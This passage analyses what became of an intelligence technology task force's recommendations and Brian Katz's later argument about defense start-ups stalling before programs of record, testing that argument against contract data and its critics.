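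The task force believed that agencies paid too much attention to the risk of buying new technology and too little to the risk of going without it. Investigators can trace the mistake if an analyst misjudges a crisis by relying on a faulty program, but nobody may notice if an analyst misses a warning because the agency never bought a program that could have found it. The task force therefore wanted agencies to weigh the possible harm from a failure against the benefits they would lose by not buying the technology.

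This is a fair point, but the task force did not explain how to weigh the harm from delay against the harm from mistakes. Suppose two programs each get one item in 50 wrong. A mistake by a program that sorts news articles wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time, but a single mistake by one that identifies missile launchers could outweigh all the time it saves. The case for moving quickly is much stronger for the news program, and agencies could have used a rule that tied the amount of testing to the harm a mistake could do.

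The task force wrote that urgency must not come at the expense of rigorous security and testing. It also warned that agencies rushing to adopt AI might not ask why they needed it for a task. But it did not recommend that they answer that question before buying a system, and only four of its 103 recommendations come under ethics and governance.

### Reception and appointments

Some of the early attention came from organizations with ties to the project, so it was not independent review. Booz Allen Hamilton, one of the sponsors, promoted the report as "practical advice". A University of Texas institute whose director was a commissioner published a summary, *ISP Participates in Task Force on Technology and Intelligence* (2021).

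The task force probably had a better chance of influencing policy through its members. Haines was Director of National Intelligence throughout Biden's term, and Kathleen Hicks, its former senior adviser, became deputy secretary of defense in February 2021. The task force had backed an existing proposal for a technology committee with three chairs, including the deputy secretary of defense. Haines and Hicks had the authority to act on ideas like these, but they had also brought their own ideas to the task force, so a later policy could reflect their views without being influenced by the report.

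The task force had asked for a chief technology officer and for the director's principal deputy to lead on innovation. Haines, however, named a chief AI officer for the IC, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026).

### What happened to the recommendations

Several of the task force's proposals later appeared in laws or bills, but many people were working on the same problems. The House Intelligence Committee had published its own study of innovation in the IC in 2020, and a national commission on AI was also making recommendations. Staff from both congressional intelligence committees had helped the task force, so the committees and the task force could have taken ideas from each other. In 2022, for instance, Congress required the Director of National Intelligence to write a technology strategy. The task force had wanted a more strategic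 approach, but the Office of Senator Michael Bennet (2022) described the requirement as a bipartisan measure backed by Bennet and Senator Ben Sasse.

The closest match is the Intelligence Innovation Board. Congress created a board with that name in the intelligence act for fiscal year 2024, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4443, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024). The shared name suggests but does not prove a connection, since the Pentagon already had a Defense Innovation Board that could have inspired both. Congress returned to the board's conflict-of-interest rules in the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025). These laws show that the board exists in law, but not whether it has met or changed what any agency buys.

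In December 2023, Congress also provided for an Intelligence Community Innovation Unit, now part of the U.S. Code. The unit would help agencies find commercial technology and move it from prototype to regular use, focusing on smaller companies with little experience in intelligence work. It resembles the task force's idea of an innovation and purchasing hub at ODNI. But Congress limited it to 50 staff and a director, gave it five years from its creation, and required ODNI to set it up only if a later spending law funded it.

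The proposed investment fund has made less progress. In June 2025, two senators from each party proposed a fund in the *Intelligence Community Technology Bridge Act of 2025*. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, the fund would help products move from research to prototypes or production, give priority to small businesses and newcomers to defense work, and be limited to $75 million a year. The task force had emphasized long-term research more, so the two funds would have had somewhat different purposes. The Senate committee later included the bridge fund in the fiscal 2026 intelligence bill it sent to Congress, but the final act has no section with that title.

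Progress in intelligence on foreign technology is harder to measure. In the 2026 act, Congress called for a formal intelligence estimate of advances in biotechnology and a strategy for sharing intelligence on emerging technologies. Both fit what the task force wanted, but they came almost five years later, and concern about China had many other causes. Congress keeps the detailed intelligence budget in a classified schedule, so outsiders cannot easily check whether agencies doubled the number of positions by 2023. In January 2025, the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Memo to the President for Intelligence* (2025) urged the next director to order net assessments of important technologies, much as the task force had four years earlier.

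ODNI has become a weaker base for such a program. The task force assigned roughly a third of its recommendations to ODNI or its leaders. In 2025 the office announced a reorganization called ODNI 2.0, and a press report it quoted in *ICYMI* described a cut of almost half its staff. The office also planned to move the National Intelligence University's programs to another institution, according to an ODNI fact sheet. Senator Tom Cotton, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, praised the changes and said Congress had meant ODNI to be a lean coordinating body. The commissioners had raised a similar concern about housing the open-source center at ODNI.

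The government kept OSINT under the CIA director rather than moving it to any of the three new homes. Under *The INT of First Resort*, ODNI's strategy for 2024 to 2026, the director remained in charge of OSINT across the IC and delegated the daily work to the head of the CIA's open-source office. ODNI had an OSINT executive to help coordinate policy and budgets, a role similar to the temporary lead the task force had recommended. The strategy described a "federated" system in which all 18 organizations took part. It also called for testing generative AI on unclassified systems, where mistakes and security problems would do less damage, and warned that such tools could invent information.

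CSIS's *The IC’s New OSINT Strategy Gets the Basics Right* praised the plan but noted that the intelligence community still had not decided where to place open-source intelligence within its organization. The Record's *ODNI releases new open-source intelligence strategy with limited details* pointed out that the six-page public version offered few specifics.

The House proposed major OSINT reforms in 2025, but the final act did not include them, Federal News Network reported. In the summer of 2026, the House committee tried again with a bill that would improve how agencies share OSINT and require a study of how AI could help manage its collection. The bill would also require the director to tell Congress how much each agency spends on OSINT and how many people work on it.

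## Pentagon, Navy Reserve and defense technology work since 2021

Since leaving CSIS in 2021, Katz has worked on defense technology as a policy adviser, a naval reservist and an employee of a company that sells to the military.

### Posts in the Pentagon and the Navy

CSIS lists Katz as a senior policy adviser in 2021 and 2022 to the under secretary of defense for intelligence and security, who oversees the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and its security rules. Katz is also an intelligence officer in the Navy Reserve, and in 2022 he went on active duty as senior intelligence officer for Navy SEAL teams in the Indo-Pacific. According to the Hudson Institute (2026), in 2023 he advised the under secretary for research and engineering, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who guides its research spending.

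His reserve duty is now with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that helps bring commercial technology into military use. DIU typically publishes a military problem, invites companies to offer products they already have, and pays for a prototype. If the prototype works, the military can order more without a new competition. The office once had a budget of $35 million and was part of the research and engineering organization, according to Blank's *The Department of Defense Is Getting Its Innovation Act Together*. It now reports to the defense secretary. Katz builds commercial technology partnerships with the intelligence community, which is close to what the task force urged in 2021.

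CSIS also lists him as an adjunct fellow. Its description of him as "currently" a Sloan fellow at Stanford's business school is out of date. By May 2026, his biography in CNAS's *From Innovation Ecosystem to Industrial Base* (2026) described him as a Stanford graduate and a mission director at Vannevar, a venture-backed company. Neither biography gives the date he joined Vannevar.

According to Vannevar Labs' *Living the mission every day*, the company's "mission teams" put its technology to use inside the US government. Katz's title therefore suggests he works with government users. A Stanford Graduate School of Business profile reports that Vannevar's annual revenue grew from $3 million to $80 million over a few years and that the company hopes to go public.

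A job advertisement for a *Mission Systems Director* at Vannevar, Katz's employer, describes AI that models adversaries' behavior, simulates campaigns and recommends a course of action, with a focus on China. The company thus sells AI for some of the work that Katz in 2020 had mainly reserved for human experts. The advertisement gives no evidence of how good the recommendations are.

### The second valley of death

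In 2021 the task force mainly blamed agency culture for the slow adoption of technology. Katz's CNAS essay puts more weight on who controls the Pentagon's budget. People in the industry have long called the gap between a working prototype and a production order the "valley of death." Katz thought DIU and more flexible contracts had narrowed that gap, but he argued that the strongest start-ups were now stuck in a second one.

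The second valley of death lies between selling a product to the Pentagon year by year and having it become a program of record, with its own line in the Pentagon's long-term budget plans. Katz described it as a jump from annual purchases in the tens of millions of dollars to commitments of more than $100 million over several years. To make the jump, a product has to get into the Program Objective Memorandum, the military's five-year funding plan.

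An earlier article, *Defense Tech's Gold Rush* (March 2026), may have introduced the idea. Stanford's Gordian Knot Center, which works on national security innovation, lists it under the name Brian Katz, with a subtitle about a "frenzy" that masks "two institutional barriers to scale". The listing has no author biography, but the name, the subject and the Stanford connection make it likely that this is the same Katz. The subtitle is a sharper warning about investors' enthusiasm than the May essay's opening, which calls the boom "real".

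Katz gave three reasons why the second gap is hard to cross. The commands that use a product can vouch for it and buy a little, but other offices control the long-term money and have reasons to protect the programs they already run. New products seldom get new money, so to fund one, someone usually has to shrink or end an existing program. And as a decision moves up to service headquarters and Congress, more people can block it and fewer are responsible for the result.

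In this invented example, a start-up builds small uncrewed boats to listen for submarines. DIU pays $15 million for six prototypes, and sailors in the Pacific test them and ask for more. But DIU's money covers only the prototypes, and the sailors have no budget for boats. The company pays its engineers with investors' money for 14 months, until it crosses the first valley when the regional command finds $40 million for a first production order.

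The command orders again the next year. The company now wants to build a factory that would halve the price of each boat, but it can't justify the cost without orders of about $120 million a year. The command cannot put those orders in the Navy's five-year plan. A Navy program office could propose them, but it would have to buy fewer patrol aircraft. The office agrees to the cut, Navy headquarters hesitates, and Congress restores the money for the aircraft at the request of a member from the district where they are built. The start-up gets another one-year order for $40 million and does not build the factory.

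Katz called companies in this position "zombie primes". A prime is a large contractor, such as Lockheed Martin, that runs major weapons programs for the Pentagon. A zombie prime is too big to fail or be bought but too small to change the market, and it hesitates to hire, build factories or strengthen its supply chain. Katz also predicted that venture capital would pull back, leaving less money for the next generation of start-ups, and that the military would keep its older equipment without gaining the large numbers of cheaper systems it might need in an Indo-Pacific war.

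### Five proposals

Katz's first proposal was for the Army, Navy and Air Force to put a named official in charge of each product's move to a program of record as soon as it reached production. Success in the field would also trigger a formal budget review, so a product would not have to wait for the next planning cycle. Congress would expand the funds that support products between production and long-term budgets, but officials would have to expand, defer or end each product by a deadline.

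He also wanted the Pentagon to reward leaders who cut weak older systems to pay for better new ones. Finally, he proposed more flexible budget categories for software, autonomy and AI services, because the existing ones date from the 1960s and suit hardware.

Under the proposals, the boat company in the example would have had a Navy official arguing for it from the first $40 million order, and money to keep operating while the Navy decided. It might also have received a clear no. The proposals do less about Congress, which could still restore the aircraft money. Katz did not say how large the transition funds should be or what would count as success in the field. The second omission matters more, because a local commander's satisfaction is very different evidence from a controlled test against rival products.

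The Pentagon had already started on some of this. It had begun to group its purchases under portfolio acquisition executives as part of a reform called the Warfighting Acquisition System, which Blank's *Solving Yesterday's Problems Will Kill You* described in 2026. Katz thought the reform was aimed at the right problem but had not yet changed long-term budgets.

Katz works for the kind of company his proposals would help, and he serves in an office whose work the essay praises. CNAS disclosed his job, said the views were his own, and noted that companies had helped pay for the essay series. Many of the people who agree about the gap he describes also have money at stake, so contract data and budget decisions test his argument better than their agreement does.

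### Start-ups' share of Pentagon contracts

Katz wrote that start-ups' share of Pentagon contract obligations, the money the Pentagon legally commits to contracts, rose from 0.6 percent to 1.3 percent in 2025. A December 2025 Reuters report by Jeans, Stone and Brock gives the same figures, citing the analytics firm Govini, but describes them as shares of contracts "to defense firms" in the first three quarters of the year. Big prime contractors had 92 percent and European companies 6.6 percent, so with start-ups they account for almost the entire total. The total therefore seems to leave out the many other businesses that sell to the Pentagon, and Katz's description is too broad.

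The share is smaller, and its recent rise much slower, when measured against all contracts. The Ronald Reagan Institute tracked 15 leading defense technology companies, including Vannevar, in its 2026 report card on defense innovation. Their share of all contracts was 0.4 percent in fiscal year 2023 and 0.8 percent in both 2024 and 2025. They received $4.3 billion in 2025.

Using a different count, the Silicon Valley Defense Group also found that companies with venture capital or private equity backing received $4.3 billion in fiscal 2025, up 22 percent, according to Defense Daily's *Federal Spending On Venture And Private Equity-Backed Companies Increased In FY ‘25* (2026). That is about 0.8 percent of the $521 billion total in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Spending Surge in Fiscal 2025 Set Contracting Record* (2026). The group's previous report, also covered by Defense Daily, found that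 spending on its top 100 start-ups more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. Katz was right that the share had grown, but in these counts the doubling came a year earlier than he said.

Which companies are counted matters even more than which total is used. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that "nontraditional" companies received more than $120 billion in fiscal 2025, nearly a quarter of all contract money. That label must cover many businesses that are not venture-backed start-ups.

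The Reagan Institute's data does support Katz's main point in another way. SpaceX, Palantir and Anduril received 84 percent of the money that went to the 15 companies. The other 12 shared about $700 million, an average of less than $60 million each. Katz said companies get stuck in that range, although the average doesn't show how many of the 12 had multiyear commitments.

### How many companies should cross?

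Other evidence suggests that the gap exists. Garfinkle (2026) reports in *The defense tech boom has become a bubble* that Shield AI, a drone company that investors valued at $12.7 billion, had military contracts but still no program of record in July 2026. An executive at the aircraft start-up Hermeus told Reuters that most companies were far from turning prototype contracts of $10 million to $30 million into major programs.

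Katz's point about competition for money is also sound. The 2027 defense request was $1.5 trillion, but the investor Blashek (2026), in *The Defense-Tech Bubble is Headed for Consolidation*, estimated that only about $480 billion of it was dependable money for buying and developing technology. Most of that was already committed to existing programs. Cuts can be hard to get through Congress. House appropriators reversed the Army's planned aviation reductions in their 2027 bill, Defense Daily reported, but the Senate Armed Services Committee kept the Army's plan for aviation purchases.

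None of this shows how many start-ups should cross. Anduril's chairman, Trae Stephens, told Reuters that the Pentagon would not create ten new primes because "there's not enough money to go around". Stephens has an interest in discouraging competitors, but his point about the budget is hard to dispute. Reaching a program of record is also "rarely realistic" for start-ups, according to an article in War on the Rocks. If the budget can support only a few new primes, most companies will fail to become one even under a good procurement system. Katz needed examples of products that beat the older system in a fair comparison and still lost the funding, but his essay doesn't give any.

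### Are the weapons cheaper and better?

Katz's argument depends on start-ups making what the military needs more of. He expected the United States to keep its aircraft carriers and submarines but thought it also needed cheaper systems that companies could build quickly and in large numbers.

In *A Skeptic’s View of the Hype Machine and Business Model*, Panter (2025), a former Navy officer, questioned whether cheap weapons suit the war the Pentagon is planning for. He argued that Ukraine's drone boats worked because they could leave from a nearby shore and faced a poorly prepared Russian fleet. In the Pacific, large crewed ships would have to carry such boats much of the way. Ukraine also had advanced air defenses, missiles and intelligence from its allies. American strikes on Iran needed stealth bombers.

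Panter also doubted that low-cost drones would stay cheap for the military. A company earns little from them once the warehouses are full, so it may sell them at a small profit and make its money from the software that controls them. The military would then pay for licenses and updates for years. Panter offered no contract prices to support this prediction.

The record in Ukraine is more damaging. The Quincy Institute's *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare* (2024) cited a *Wall Street Journal* finding that most small drones from American start-ups had failed in combat there. Users called them expensive, glitchy and hard to repair. The Reagan Institute's report card put the frontline effectiveness of US drones at 10 percent, compared with 90 percent for Ukrainian drones that cost 16 to 160 times less. Executives from Anduril and Palantir sit on the report card's advisory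 board, so the institute had little reason to exaggerate the failure.

Small drones are only one product, and newer models may be better. Stone (2026), in *Defense startups raid auto and fracking sectors for parts*, described companies using car chips and fracking pipes to make weapons faster and at lower cost. These methods could plausibly save money, but the article contains little evidence of how the weapons perform in combat. The evidence supports giving start-ups a fair chance to compete for long-term money, but it is too thin to support Katz's general description of them as "superior performers".

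### Scrutiny and long-term commitments

The Quincy Institute was also worried about oversight. It mainly criticized Replicator, a plan Kathleen Hicks announced as deputy defense secretary in 2023 to field large numbers of autonomous weapons within about two years. It feared that investors' need for quick profits would push AI weapons into use before anyone had tested them properly, and it wanted Congress to set rules for start-ups as well as prime contractors.

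One of its examples was Rebellion Defense, which had helped pay for Katz's task force. Rebellion reached a valuation of $1 billion because investors hoped it would win a large government contract. In 2023 it failed to win Pentagon funding for its main battlefield product, and its chief executive resigned. Private investors bore the loss. The Quincy Institute argued that the government would be more tempted to rescue such a company if it already held large contracts. Programs of record would create that kind of dependence, so Katz's remedy could cause the "too large to fail" problem he was warning about.

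Faster buying has already coincided with less competition. Bloomberg Government's *Thousands of Pentagon Vendors Operate Mostly Without Competition* (2026) reports that fiscal 2025 spending rose 57 percent to $97 billion on companies that received at least 90 percent of their money from the Army, Navy or Air Force without competing for it. The figure covers more than 7,000 suppliers of all kinds, so it is weak evidence about start-ups in particular. But it does show why a product should be compared with its rivals before it wins a long-term budget, even if it has succeeded early.

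Katz wanted the Pentagon to drop older systems more readily, but he also wanted new ones to have the lasting budget lines that make systems hard to drop, and the essay doesn't resolve this conflict. His deadlines for expanding or ending a product apply before it becomes a program of record. After that, a drone from 2027 could be as hard to drop in 2037 as the aircraft it replaced. Blank raised a related worry in his 2026 essay, that a faster system would still buy weapons for past problems. Regular competitions after a product enters the five-year plan would help, but they would also weaken the certainty that persuades a company to build a factory.

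### Investors have not left

Katz's most testable prediction was that private capital would "inevitably pull back" if the path to long-term budgets stayed blocked. Venture funds accept many failures because they expect a few companies to grow enormously, and they usually have about ten years to return money to their own investors. If successful start-ups grow only as fast as ordinary defense contractors, they cannot make up for the losses.

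Investors have so far kept funding defense technology. Venture investment in the sector reached a record $37.9 billion in a single quarter, according to Garfinkle's *Defense tech VC hit a record $37.9 billion last quarter* (November 2026). The first quarter's $19.8 billion was also a record at the time. Katz set no date and made his prediction conditional, so this does not refute him, but it shows that investors will tolerate the gap for longer than the essay's urgent tone implies.

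They may be expecting it to close. In CNAS's *Defense Tech's Big Test* (2026), part of the same series, venture investor and former Pentagon official Mela Louise Norman pointed to large new commitments for low-cost munitions and Congress's wider use of multiyear purchases. She acknowledged that in the past the Pentagon had used such tools almost entirely for the established primes. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *‘If you don't act now, it will be existential’* that defense technology executives were still calling for the Pentagon's "Industrial Age" bureaucracy to adapt in November 2026.

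Investors may also be overpaying. FitzGerald (2026), in *A Tale of Two Markets*, described growing unease despite the record sums, and Blashek predicted in August that the bubble would burst within 18 months. A crash caused by inflated prices could look much like the retreat Katz predicted. Katz's explanation would be more convincing if investors stayed with companies that had won programs of record and left equally capable companies that had not won them.
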